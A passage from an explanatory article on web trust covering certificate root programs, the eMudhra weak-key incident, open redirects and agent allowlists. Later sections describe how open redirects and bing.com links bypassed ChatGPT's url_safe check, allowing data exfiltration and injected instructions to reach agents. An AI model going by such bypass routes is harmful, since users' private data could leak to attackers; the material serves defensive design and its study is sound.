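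Google requires three weeks' notice and its express approval before a CA extends Chrome's trust to an outside operator. SECOM had asked about the paperwork in December 2024. Google replied that no form was necessary, because it understood that SECOM owned everything involved. SECOM confirmed that it owned both roots but did not mention JPRS. Google found the JPRS intermediates in August 2026, 16 months after the cross-signing, while reviewing an entry in the shared database. By then the intermediates had issued 53,990 certificates, all but 28 of them after the cross-signing.

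This seems to have caused no harm. SECOM found no false certificates, and Google had approved two other JPRS intermediates in 2024, so SECOM kept issuing and revoked nothing. Its mistake was to examine only the two roots that the cross-certificate would join and not the certificates beneath the second. Its staff must now trace every resulting chain before they sign. SECOM also reported the related lapse of issuing five intermediates for Cybertrust Japan without Apple's approval.

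Symantec had done something similar on a larger scale between 2009 and 2016, when it repeatedly cross-signed part of the US government's internal certificate system. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made browsers accept every certificate in that system, including those from unaudited CAs. The government had also applied to join Mozilla's root store through the normal process, but Mozilla thought the application was unlikely ever to succeed.

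In both cases the software followed every valid chain, but the people running the root program knew only about the chains that CAs had disclosed.

### Limits on what one CA can do

Several recent rules reduce how many keys browsers trust and how long they trust them. From 15 September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two roots from each CA, not counting those it is already phasing out and occasional exceptions. DigiCert therefore scheduled its new website certificates to move to its two remaining roots on 12 November 2026. Most of its customers will not need to do anything, but those whose software requires a particular older root will have to change that software.

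Chrome and Mozilla are also retiring root keys more than 15 years old. Many date from before 2012, when the Baseline Requirements first made CAs create root keys in front of an auditor. Mozilla stopped accepting 14 old roots for websites in 2026 and will drop another 19 in April 2027, including the one SECOM used for its cross-certificate.

A third rule, which Google began enforcing in June 2026, restricts each root in Chrome's store to website certificates. Many older roots also serve email, signed documents or programs, so a change made for one purpose can disturb the others. Firmaprofesional's *Chrome Root Program Policy* (2026), an incident report from a Spanish CA, describes how the rule affected the company. Firmaprofesional did not reply to a draft of the rule that Google circulated in November 2024, but later confirmed twice that it intended to comply. In July 2026 Google notified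 the company that its root still had intermediates for other purposes, and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional chose to withdraw that root from Chrome's store and arranged for DigiCert to issue its customers' website certificates.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of website certificates to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Shorter lifetimes make a cut-off date far more effective, because certificates issued before it expire sooner. When Chrome stopped accepting new NetLock certificates, the limit was 398 days, so a certificate issued on the last permitted day, 31 July 2025, could have lasted until 2 September 2026. With a 47-day limit, it would have expired on 16 September 2025.

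### Who should hold this power

A few companies decide which CAs can do business on the web, and one of them, Google, reserves the right to act at its "sole discretion". Google also has a conflict of interest, because it sets the rules for competitors of its own CA, which as of September 2025 had issued about 9 percent of unexpired certificates.

The European Union tried to shift some of this power to governments. Its revised eIDAS regulation, on electronic identity, requires browsers to recognise website certificates from providers that member states have approved. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) reports critics' argument that the regulation's criteria are less rigorous and less transparent than Mozilla's, and that browser makers would have to admit CAs that failed their own tests. Legislators added an amendment meant to protect browser makers' freedom to keep the web secure.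 According to Unmitigated Risk, the two sides were still negotiating in 2025 over how to separate these certificates from ordinary ones.

The Fina case gives the critics some support, because Fina was on the EU's list of approved providers. But it was on Microsoft's list too, so a company's judgement is no guarantee either. Watching the members of a list closely and removing the bad ones probably matters more than who keeps it.

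CAs have some influence over the rules. Google originally proposed to limit roots to 7 years but extended this to 15 after hearing from CAs and studying public data, according to its *Moving Forward, Together*. A CA can also dispute the facts of its case. When Firmaprofesional corrected Google's description of two intermediates, Google accepted the correction, though this did not change the outcome. Because the discussion is largely public, outsiders can judge whether Google treats its competitors fairly.

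The other common objection is that the rules bind small CAs more tightly than large ones. Symantec had more than a year to wind down after the final plan, while Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock had two months. The difference is partly reasonable, since removing Symantec suddenly would have caused warnings across the web and, as Google argued, taught people to ignore them. Still, a large CA knows that browser makers will hesitate to remove it. In September 2025 the organisation behind Let's Encrypt accounted for 46.5 percent of unexpired certificates, and the four largest CAs together for about 89 percent. Removals and stricter rules can add to this concentration, as when Symantec's and Firmaprofesional's customers moved to DigiCert.

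Google is responding by making it easier for sites to change CA. From March 2027, every CA in Chrome's store must let customers obtain and renew certificates automatically. A site whose software already renews its certificate every few weeks should be able to switch with little work. That would help a good deal, but no root program has tried to remove a CA as large as Let's Encrypt.

### The same questions for an agent's allowlist

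A vendor that supplies an agent with a list of approved sites has a role much like a root program's. A developer choosing an agent could ask for an equivalent of each part of Chrome's system.

| Feature | Chrome's root program | What to ask of an agent's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Published criteria, an application and a public discussion | Does the vendor publish its reasons for each entry, and does the entry permit reading, sending or both? |
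| Audit | An outside audit every year | Who tests which strangers can write on the site, and who can read what the agent sends there? |
| Incidents | A public report of every breach | Does the vendor publish the injections and leaks that came through approved sites? |
| Appeal | CAs can dispute findings and ask for exceptions | Can a site's owner challenge a refusal or a removal? |
| Expiry | Root keys last at most 15 years | Does each entry lapse unless someone checks it again? |
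| Removal | Usually a cut-off date, after which old certificates run out | How soon does a removal reach every running agent? |

Some of these are harder to provide for websites than for CAs. A CA applies to join Chrome's store and submits to audits because it could hardly sell website certificates otherwise. A kettle shop may not know it is on an agent's list, so the vendor can't demand incident reports from the shop and has to do the testing itself.

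Root programs also assess CAs on a much narrower task than judging whether a site is safe for an agent. A CA's main job is to tie keys to names, so the Baseline Requirements can define correct issuance in detail. Nobody could write similar rules for site safety, because it depends on the page and on what the agent is doing there.

Removing a site from an agent's allowlist should be easier than removing a certificate authority from a browser, because the vendor doesn't have to wait for old certificates to expire and can delete an entry as soon as something goes wrong. The vendor could also let the agent keep reading a site but block it from sending data there. These restrictions hurt users whose tasks fail and the site's owner, who may lose sales because of one customer's review.

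Before adding an entry, a vendor should also check what else it lets in, which SECOM failed to do with its cross-certificate. An approved site may display forms that another company runs, or redirect visitors to unapproved addresses.

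## The eMudhra key failure of 2026 and software outside the browser

On 30 April 2025 eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, created 24 intermediate certificates. Eight had private keys so weak that anyone could guess them, and nobody reported the problem for more than 17 months. During that time an attacker could have signed a certificate for any website without breaking into anything. The main browsers would have refused such a certificate because they make extra checks. Much other software lacks those checks, including programs AI agents commonly use to fetch pages.

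### Eight bits instead of 384

A private key is a secret number. For the type eMudhra used, it should be random and about 384 bits long, which allows about 2³⁸⁴ possible keys, a number with 116 digits. eMudhra's eight keys were no more than 8 bits long, which allows at most 256. Helme (2026) confirmed in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that all eight had this flaw. He notes that the certificates themselves looked normal and passed every check of their structure. Six of the intermediates could issue certificates for websites, and the other two were for signing programs.

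eMudhra blamed a faulty script, according to Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*. The company ran the script during its key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its keys. The script produced a second, weaker set of keys, with labels that resembled those of the proper ones. Hindustan Times' *eMudhra shuts global website certificate business after key flaws exposed* (2026) adds that, by eMudhra's account, its staff then used the weaker keys by mistake.

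Outsiders have had no way to check this. Antipov (2026) notes that eMudhra had not published the script, in a Russian news report of 2 November titled *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам*. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs a network-monitoring service, guessed that example code had been used in production, but said it was hard to know. His comment, from Ars Technica, is reprinted in Tsai (2026), *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*.

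### Three days to block the keys

On 17 October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne found the flaw while checking the Common CA Database. He signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys and sent the results to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and eMudhra. This let him prove that he had the keys without sending them to anyone.

Google blocked the intermediates in Chrome that evening, and Mozilla blocked them in Firefox a few hours later. eMudhra revoked them on 18 October. Apple began blocking them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. DigiNotar, by comparison, had kept its breach secret for six weeks.

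The makers of other software had less time. They received a private warning on 19 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site about the incident. Mozilla's Dennis Jackson announced the flaw publicly the next day, before many of them had a fix ready. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, later found a forged certificate dated less than an hour after the announcement.

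A longer silence might not have helped much, though. The certificates were public, so anyone could have run the same check as Wayne. Several people recovered the keys on their own, and some said so openly. Besides blocking the eight intermediates, Mozilla then removed the eMudhra root above them from its store. Google announced that Chrome would do the same, and Apple blocked the root on 23 October.

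### Why removing eMudhra's root was not enough

Another CA, Sectigo, had cross-signed all eight intermediates in May 2025. A newer CA usually wants such a signature because older devices may not have its root in their stores. Sectigo's signatures lead to an old root, AAA Certificate Services, which still carries the name Comodo CA Limited. The Comodo business that an intruder attacked in 2011 was later renamed Sectigo.

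Each weak key therefore had two certificates, and a program could accept a forged website certificate by either of two routes. In outline, they were:

1. eMudhra's root → eMudhra's intermediate → forged certificate
2. Sectigo's root → eMudhra's intermediate → forged certificate

Removing eMudhra's root closes only one of the two paths through which software can trust the website intermediates. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) lists 12 certificates for the six website intermediates, two for each. It explains that some Mac tools would still accept the six signed by Sectigo after an administrator had deleted eMudhra's root.

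This trust is transitive. The software trusts Sectigo, and Sectigo vouched for an eMudhra intermediate, so the software trusts whatever that intermediate signs. If a cautious administrator had decided in 2025 that eMudhra was careless and deleted its root from the company's computers, programs on those computers would still have accepted certificates from these intermediates. The administrator would probably not have known, which is the danger Christianson and Harbison warned about.

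Sectigo's signatures correctly tied eMudhra's name to eight keys that belonged to eMudhra. But a certificate does not show how carefully its owner made the key. Sectigo relied on eMudhra to make the keys carefully, and so did everyone whose software contained Sectigo's root.

Sectigo has revoked its certificates for the intermediates, but this helps only where software checks for revocation. An administrator can delete Sectigo's root, but Apple warns that some tools might then fail to verify websites that use the root through unaffected intermediates. The precise fix is to block only the intermediates, whichever root they lead to. Mozilla did this with DigiNotar in 2011, and all the major browser makers did it with eMudhra. It requires software that can keep a list of blocked certificates as well as a list of trusted roots.

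### Earlier incidents at eMudhra

eMudhra had already had trouble with the same six website intermediates in June 2025. A CA must sign each of its lists of revoked certificates with the key of the intermediate concerned. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025) contains the company's report that on 29 May it had published six lists signed with the wrong keys, so that software could not verify them. Sectigo noticed and sent eMudhra an email on 3 June, which eMudhra's mail filter quarantined. A second email got through on 5 June, and eMudhra published correct lists the next morning.

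The company said staff had chosen the wrong key configuration in a manual process. It promised to automate the process and check every signature before publication, and later reported that it had done both.

This error may have had the same cause as the weak keys, but that is a guess, and the 2025 report does not mention weak keys. eMudhra now says that it had two sets of keys with similar labels. If its staff signed the May lists with the strong keys while the certificates contained the weak ones, the signatures would have failed in this way. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the main record of the later incident, lists the earlier one under "See Also", but that does not establish a common cause.

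eMudhra seems to have been using the weak keys by June 2025. A revocation list is valid only if the CA signs it with the private key that matches its certificate, and the keys matching these six certificates were the weak ones. If the lists of 6 June were valid, as eMudhra reported, it must have signed them with those keys. Its new automated check would not have caught this, because it tested whether each signature was valid, and signatures made with a weak key are valid.

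Other reports concerned late disclosure of CA certificates. In November 2025, eMudhra employee naveen.ml (2025) disclosed in *eMudhra emSign PKI Services : Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates in CCADB* that the company had created four CA certificates in July 2024. It took 67 days to enter two of them in the Common CA Database and 74 days to enter the others, while Google's rules allowed seven. Google found the delay while considering eMudhra's application to its root program. eMudhra had reported a similar lapse in May 2025.

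A commenter asked whether refresher training would prevent a third case, and how sure eMudhra was that it had found everything. eMudhra answered that it relied mainly on a new mandatory check by a second person, and that its review had focused on CAs created in 2024. The weak keys dated from April 2025, outside that focus, and a review of late paperwork probably would not have tested them anyway.

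These reports described manual steps that nobody properly checked, and eMudhra's account of its key ceremony describes another such step. But nothing in the reports suggested that anyone could guess a key. Many CAs have filed similar reports without having such a failure, so it would be easy to read too much into these in hindsight.

### What protected browsers

Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari had a defence before anyone knew about the weak keys, because they require timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, the logs contain no certificates from these intermediates for the period, so nobody could have used a forged certificate against those browsers.

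The block lists added a second defence from 17 October. Chrome and Firefox regularly download short lists of certificates to refuse, separately from full software updates. Google and Mozilla added the intermediates to these lists, so users did not have to install anything. The lists name the intermediates directly, so they also closed the route through Sectigo.

Most other programs had neither defence. Helme's examples are curl (a command-line tool for fetching web addresses), the version-control program git, and software written in Python, Go or Java, or for Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. By default, these programs read their accepted roots from a file on disk and do not check whether a CA has revoked a certificate. They also do not check for log timestamps. They would have accepted a forged certificate throughout the 17 months, and the revocations of October 2026 had no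 effect on them.

An attack on such a program would also have left nothing in the logs. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reports that eMudhra found no evidence of misuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who guessed a key could forge certificates without accessing eMudhra's systems or reporting them to anyone.

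One computer can run both kinds of software. On a Mac, Safari and Mail have rejected the intermediates since 19 October. The copies of curl, git and python3 that Apple supplies read a separate file of roots, and for certificates that lead to a root in that file, they ignore both Apple's block and any revocation. Apple promised to fix this in a later macOS update. Until then, a cautious administrator could only delete whole roots from the file and had to check after every system update in case it had restored them.

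### How the fix reached other software

Outside the browser, several people usually have to act before a fix takes effect. Many Python programs use certifi, a package that contains a copy of Mozilla's list of roots. After Mozilla changes its list, certifi's maintainers have to release a new version, and the developers or users of each program have to install it. If the program runs in a container, a sealed bundle that includes everything the program needs, someone must also rebuild and restart the container before the program stops using the old list.

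| Software | How the fix arrived | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox | Block lists sent to the browser on 17 October | Nothing |
| Safari, Mail and apps that use Apple's security software | An automatic update from 19 October | Nothing |
| Apple's copies of curl, git and python3 | A later macOS update | Install the update, or delete roots by hand |
| Python programs that use certifi | A new certifi version, numbered for 19 October | Install it separately for each program |
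| Node | New releases of versions 22, 24 and 26 | Update Node on every machine |
| Go programs | New releases of Go | Rebuild and reinstall each program |
| Electron desktop apps | New releases of Electron | Wait for each app's maker to adopt one |

Electron, a kit for building desktop apps, needed its own update even though it is built around the same engine as Chrome. Developers therefore can't assume that a tool has Chrome's protection just because it displays pages as Chrome does.

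Some makers were slower. The information site's list of fixes marked FreeBSD, an operating system, and Bun, an alternative to Node, as "pending". Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography, predicted a clean-up "bigger than Heartbleed", the 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library. In remarks that Tsai reprints, he expected the longest delays with household devices, containers, forgotten Linux machines and neglected command-line tools that have their own copies of the roots.

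### Cloudflare's measurements

Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026), published on 30 October, is the main public evidence on whether anyone used the weak keys and how much software still accepted them. Cloudflare began repairing its most important systems on 19 October. Antipov reports that the company then searched its source code with AI, which took four hours to find the remaining programs that might be vulnerable. By 30 October, it had fixed all its priority systems, and only a few minor ones remained.

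From 21 October Cloudflare also logged attempts to use the weak keys in connections through Pingora, its proxy software, and counted about 22,000 in a week. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) explains that Pingora handles connections to the servers of Cloudflare's customers.

Most of these appear harmless. About two thirds went to test sites set up to check whether software was safe. Nearly all the rest went to servers whose owners had apparently used the weak keys to make their own certificates. In about 160 cases, less than 1 percent, the certificate named a different domain from the one Cloudflare was trying to reach. A program that checked the name would have rejected these certificates, some of which named domains connected with household devices. They looked more like certificates that someone had installed on a server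 than attempts to intercept traffic.

Cloudflare found no signs of interception, but its log covers a small part of the web's connections. An attacker who intercepted traffic between a laptop and a website that doesn't use Cloudflare would not appear in it. Even within Cloudflare's network, a few targeted attacks would be much harder to spot than a large campaign. The log also began four days after Wayne's report, so it doesn't cover the 17 months before.

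To estimate how much software was still exposed, Cloudflare sent about 50 million probes through its challenge pages, which check whether visitors are bots. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected the dangerous certificates. Android's WebView, which apps use to display web pages, accepted them in about 30 to 40 percent of probes. Automated clients accepted them more often, and in traffic from large networks the acceptance rate was above half. Repairs went quickly at first and then slowed noticeably.

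These percentages do not apply to internet users in general, because bots make up an unusually large share of visitors to challenge pages. This makes the figures more relevant to agents, but only loosely, because the published summaries do not separate AI agents from scrapers and other automated programs. The probes may also have missed some simple clients. If a visitor had to run a script on the challenge page to trigger the probe, a bare curl request would not have triggered it.

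### Broken sites and eMudhra's exit

Blocking the eight intermediates probably inconvenienced very few people, because the logs held no website certificates from them. Removing the root was more disruptive, because the root also supported eMudhra's ordinary business. The company estimated that its customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates.

Some were not ready, and users told Mozilla that they could not load the sites of India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre and of the government's registration service for small businesses. Mozilla Bugzilla lists both complaints as duplicates of the eMudhra case. IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) reports that government sources called the effect on Indian websites and apps limited and temporary, and said that the domestic digital signatures eMudhra provides under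 Indian regulation were unaffected. India's IT ministry nevertheless opened an investigation.

Failures like these could also push an agent toward a tool that makes fewer checks. Firefox would block the small-business site, but an old copy of curl might load it. The site was genuine in this case, but the agent couldn't tell that from the fact that curl loaded it.

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to "voluntarily withdraw" from the global website certificate business. It also called the scrutiny it had received "disproportionate", Hindustan Times reported. The company could fairly say that nobody had shown any harm and that the faulty intermediates had issued no customer certificates. But a forger needed only one of the keys, so the danger did not depend on how many certificates the intermediates had issued. By the time eMudhra withdrew, Mozilla had removed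 the root and Google had said it would follow, so little of the business remained.

According to AiSeek, Microsoft issued an emergency Windows update on 26 October that removed six eMudhra roots and one cross-signed certificate. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eight more CAs were revoked. Mozilla's record was still open on 10 November, with two requests for information outstanding.

### Agents that fetch pages without a browser

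An agent's exposure depends on which program opens the connection. Gemini in Chrome and Claude for Chrome load pages in Chrome, so Chrome's checks apply. A coding agent that runs curl or a Python script has only the checks that those programs make. One agent may do both in a single task, such as reading a library's documentation in a browser and then downloading the library from the command line. When an agent uses a search tool that its provider hosts, the provider's servers fetch the pages, and the user usually can't see what they check.

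A forged certificate could do the most damage on the command line. Helme singles out installers that people download and run with no check beyond the encrypted connection, and build systems that hold credentials for cloud accounts. Coding agents often work with both. An attacker who replaced an installer would not need a prompt injection, because the agent would already be planning to run the file.

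The agent's connection to its model is also at risk. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent's software, often a Python or Node program, sends it the whole context over the internet and carries out the tool calls that come back. An attacker who could impersonate the provider to an unpatched copy of that software could read the context and write the tool calls directly. The attacker would still have to divert the traffic, which is generally easier on a café's Wi-Fi than inside a data centre.

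Developers can test for this flaw using the information site's test pages, whose certificates depend on the compromised intermediates. A program that loads one of these pages without an error is still exposed. The test has to run in the same container or virtual machine as the agent, with the same tools, because a result from the developer's own browser doesn't show whether the agent's tools are exposed.

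Developers can also reduce the number of programs they have to keep patched. When Cloudflare repaired Pingora, it protected every customer connection that passed through that software. A developer could similarly route all of an agent's traffic through one proxy that requires log timestamps and receives block lists quickly. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to do this, so whoever runs it could read the user's messages and passwords. It would also need prompt repairs, since one outdated proxy would expose every agent behind it.

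## Open redirects: approved links that lead elsewhere

A link to an approved site can take an agent to an unapproved one, even when every certificate is genuine and the agent's software is up to date. This happens when the approved site forwards visitors to another address, which is called a redirect. The redirect is open if anyone who writes a link can choose the destination.

### How a redirect works

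Suppose the kettle shop is at example.com and the manufacturer publishes the kettle's manual at example.org. The shop wants to know how many customers read the manual, so it links to this address on its own site:

`example.com/out?to=example.org`

A customer's browser requests that address from the shop's server. The server records the click and replies with the manufacturer's address and a status code that means "go elsewhere". The browser then requests the manual from example.org without asking the customer. Each of these requests is called a hop. The browser checks a certificate at each hop and finds nothing wrong, because it has reached the shop and then the manufacturer.

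The redirect is open if the shop's server accepts any destination after "to=". A stranger could then write a link ending in example.net and post it in a review. The link would still start with the shop's domain, so a check of that domain would approve it.

### Why sites keep redirects

*Exploitable Redirects on the Web* (Shue, Kalafut and Gupta, 2008) gives several ordinary reasons for redirects. A site may use them to send visitors to a page that has moved, to catch visitors who mistype its name, or to count clicks on links to other sites, which it otherwise can't see. Advertising systems also use redirects to count clicks, and a link shortener does little except redirect. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) distinguishes these deliberate services from accidental open redirects, but warns that the deliberate ones may only partly prevent abuse.

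Many sign-in systems also need redirects. Under OAuth, a standard that lets one site sign users in through another, the sign-in service sends the browser back to the first site with a token that grants access. The service should send tokens only to addresses on an approved list. Ullrich (2026) points out in *Open Redirects* that an open redirect at a listed address can pass the token on to someone else. In February 2026, Ullrich's decoy servers recorded a rise in scans for redirects, most of them from a single network address.

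### How common open redirects are

Shue and colleagues crawled about 2.5 million pages and found 557,646 working redirects among the links that contained a destination. They could test 161,142 of these by replacing the destination with a page of their own and checking whether the site sent them there. It did in 128,058 cases, or 79 percent. Another 2,346 links had some protection, but trivial changes defeated it.

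The 79 percent is a share of the links tested, not of websites. The 815,779 candidate links came from only 4,978 domains, so a few sites could account for a large part of the total. Still, the sample of popular sites had the highest proportion of open redirects, which is a problem for allowlists because developers are most likely to approve popular sites.

In *Do (Not) Follow the White Rabbit*, Khodayari, Glauber and Pellegrino (2025) estimated that about 8.7 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites had an open redirect. The true share is probably higher, because part of their search relied on telltale patterns in addresses, and in one test this method missed 76 percent of the open redirects. They also found that an attacker could use about 11.5 percent of these redirects to do more harm than forwarding a visitor, such as running code on the trusted site itself.

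### Government links that led to a scam

In March 2011 the US government and the link shortener Bitly introduced a service to make short links easier to trust. Whenever someone shortened an address ending in .gov or .mil, the short link began with 1.USA.gov. Nextgov's *Think twice before you click that dot-gov link from your cellphone* (2012) quotes officials' promise that every such link would lead to "a trustworthy source of official government information".

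In October 2012 spammers shortened links to open redirects on real government sites, including one belonging to Vermont's labour department. The short links took people through the government sites to a work-at-home scam that looked like a financial news page. Using click data published by the shortening service, Symantec counted 43,049 clicks to the scam sites between 12 and 18 October, from at least 124 countries. After a surge on the last day, these clicks made up about 15 percent of the service's traffic.

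According to Dell SecureWorks' *U.S. Government Websites Abused in Ongoing Spam Campaign*, the spammers wanted any server, government or not, with a vulnerable version of a common web publishing program, and some of those servers had .gov addresses. They put each short link in only a few messages, so blocking individual links achieved little. Krebs on Security found spammers using the same method almost four years later.

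The service checked nothing beyond the domain ending of the long address, so the officials' promise could hold only if no .gov or .mil site had an open redirect.

### Phishing through Google and Bing

Phishers still use redirects, including Google's and Bing's. In *How often are redirects used in phishing in 2026?*, Kopriva (2026) reviewed slightly more than 350 phishing messages from the first quarter of the year and found redirects in just over 21 percent. The monthly share fell from 32 percent in January to 16.5 percent in March, but the sample is too small and haphazard to establish a trend. Much of it came from Kopriva's own filters and spam traps. The redirect count also includes a few link shorteners.

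A year earlier, Kopriva's *Another day, another phishing campaign abusing google.com open redirects* (2025) had traced the link in a fake account warning to a redirect that Google uses for hotel bookings. The link included a code that Google's server checked, but the code did not restrict the destination. Phishers had used the same code in two campaigns about two months apart. An older code, which had appeared in a public malware report in August 2023, still worked in May 2025.

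Shue and colleagues had proposed a way to prevent this 17 years before. The site calculates a code for each link from the destination and a secret that only the site knows:

code = H(secret, destination)

H is a hash function, as in the Certificate Transparency logs. When someone follows the link, the server repeats the calculation and redirects only if the codes match. An attacker who changes the destination can't calculate the new code without the secret.

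A site can also restrict redirects to a list of permitted destinations, but the list needs upkeep. Or it can show a page warning visitors that they are about to leave, though people may ignore the warning once they have seen too many. The page could be more useful to an agent than to a person, because following its link requires a separate request that the agent's software can check.

### Is an open redirect a vulnerability?

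Google says in *Open redirectors* that it will not file a bug for an open redirect alone. Critics say that people trust the address they see when they hover over a link, and then don't check the address bar after they arrive. Google replies that the hover text was never a reliable sign of safety, because a page can tamper with it. It prefers to detect phishing directly, and argues that a few "properly monitored" redirects bring clear benefits at very little practical risk.

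The business software company Odoo also rejects such reports. It argues that anyone who would fall for a redirect would also fall for a lookalike domain, which an attacker can simply register. Removing redirects would therefore protect few people and would break features that Odoo's customers use.

MITRE's *CWE-601*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, classifies the open redirect as a weakness but rates the likelihood of exploitation as low. It also notes that a search engine might redirect to arbitrary addresses on purpose. CIRCL's *CWE-601* lists 2,460 published vulnerabilities under this entry. Khodayari and colleagues put open redirects at about 1 percent of the main public register of vulnerabilities, compared with 37 percent for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs on a trusted site.

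Kopriva objects that Google's position takes too little responsibility for the trust people place in its domains. He also doubts that a redirect is properly monitored if it accepts a code that researchers publicly linked to phishing years ago. The second objection seems stronger to me than the first, because it

 tests Google's claim by Google's own standard.

### What changes when the visitor is an agent

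Google's point about hover text also applies to agents. The usual allowlist checks a link's first address, much as a person reads the hover text, and has a similar weakness. Software can at least read the real address behind a link, but that address doesn't reveal where an open redirect ends.

Checking the address on arrival protects an agent much less than it protects a person. A person who lands on a phishing page and notices the wrong address can usually leave before typing a password. Once an agent has loaded a page, the text and any injected instructions may already be in its context, and the request may have sent private data to the server. Software can compare addresses more reliably than a tired person can, but it has to do so before each request.

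Odoo's argument about lookalike domains fails against a working allowlist. A lookalike might fool a person, but the software would refuse it because it is not on the list. An open redirect on an approved site therefore gives an attacker a link with an approved domain, which a newly registered lookalike does not.

Google's phishing detection may help an agent that browses in Chrome if the destination is a known phishing page. It is less likely to catch a page that looks harmless to people but contains instructions for a model.

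Google accepts reports of open redirects whose impact goes beyond phishing. One of its examples is a redirect that bypasses a Content Security Policy, a site's list of the places its pages may load material from. A redirect that gets past an agent's allowlist is much the same failure, so there is a good case for treating it as a real flaw even under Google's policy.

### ChatGPT and the Bing links

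The security company Tenable found such a flaw in ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT displayed a link or an image, a check called url_safe tested whether its address was safe. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports that the check was based partly on the domain and that links that failed were removed. The check mattered for privacy as well as phishing, because displaying an image, like reading a page, sends a request that can contain private data.

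ChatGPT's check always approved addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that record the click and then redirect to the listed site. Every site in Bing's index therefore had an address that the check would approve, including sites it would have refused under their own domains.

The bypass worked because Bing created a link for any site it indexed, and ChatGPT treated Bing's domain as a sign that the destination was safe. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) called this "essentially an open redirect as a service". Strictly, the Bing links were not open redirects, because nobody could change where a given link led. Shue and colleagues had left fixed redirects out of their study for that reason. A code calculated from the destination would not have prevented the bypass, since the links did not need to be altered.

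Tenable reported the problem on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. Tenable asked for updates six times up to 4 March 2025 and then published its advisory with no fix available. In July 2025 OpenAI said it had improved the check, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), which concerns a different flaw. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that a further improvement around August stopped several related attacks.

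It is unclear whether either change closed the Bing route. Some of the successful GPT-5 demonstrations in Tenable's November 2025 account relied on the Bing links. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so the route was probably still open about eight months after the first report. Tenable says only that it worked with OpenAI to fix "some of the vulnerabilities".

### Checking one address, every address or none

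A developer who keeps an allowlist can close this gap by checking every hop. The agent's software has to turn off automatic redirects and do the following:

1. Check the first address against the list and request it only if it passes.
2. If the reply is a redirect, read the new address without requesting it.
3. Check the new address in the same way, and either request it, refuse it or ask the user.
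4. Repeat until a page arrives or the chain reaches a set limit.

Software that follows redirects should check each address before requesting it. Checking only the final address would be simpler, but by then every server along the way has received a request. A browser agent must check every new page the browser tries to open, whatever caused it, because a page can also forward visitors with a script or a timed refresh.

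A stricter rule is to refuse every redirect to another host, even if the destination is approved.

| Rule | What it stops | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Check the first address only | Links that openly name an unapproved site | No redirects |
| Check every hop | Also redirects from approved sites to unapproved ones | Links that pass through an unapproved click counter, shortener or sign-in service, even if they end at an approved site |
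| Refuse redirects to other hosts | Also redirects between approved sites | All of the above, plus pages that have moved to another host and sites that forward visitors between their own host names |

There seem to be no published measurements of how many pages each rule breaks. The crawls by Shue and colleagues give a rough idea of the scale. Only 0.92 to 1.7 percent of links contained a destination, and about two thirds of those were working redirects. These figures are old and leave out redirects whose links hide the destination. Which tasks fail also matters more than the average. The strictest rule might rarely affect an agent that reads documentation, but it could stop an agent from starting a task that requires signing in through another company's service.

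For most agents with an allowlist, checking every hop is probably the best choice. When this blocks a harmless click counter, the developer can allow that address for redirects only, so the agent can pass through it but not read pages there. The developer should first check that the counter doesn't forward visitors to whatever address the link contains, even though the next hop will still be checked. Asking the user about every blocked hop would be worse. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which cites redirects as one reason not to rely on site lists, warns that frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings.

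### How current fetch tools treat redirects

WebFetch, a tool in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, combines two of these rules. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), based on an inspection of the running program, found that WebFetch automatically follows redirects within the same host. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify, if a redirect leads to a different host, the tool reports the new address to the model, which then makes a new request. Permission applies to one host name at a time, so approval for the first host does not carry over to the second.

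This design keeps most redirects working and gives the software another chance to block a request. How much protection it adds depends on who or what decides the second permission request. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides most of these requests instead of the user. WebFetch also checks domains against a list of forbidden sites, but an attacker's new domain is unlikely to be on it.

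Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a separate tool for developers who build their own agents. The tool accepts a list of allowed domains and can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or an earlier search result. The second restriction makes it harder for a model to put private data into a new address. It protects less against an open redirect, because an attacker can put the complete link on a page the agent reads. The tool's main documentation page doesn't mention redirects, so developers who depend on the domain list should test it with a harmless redirect from an allowed site to one that isn't on the list.

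## AI assistants that leaked data through approved domains

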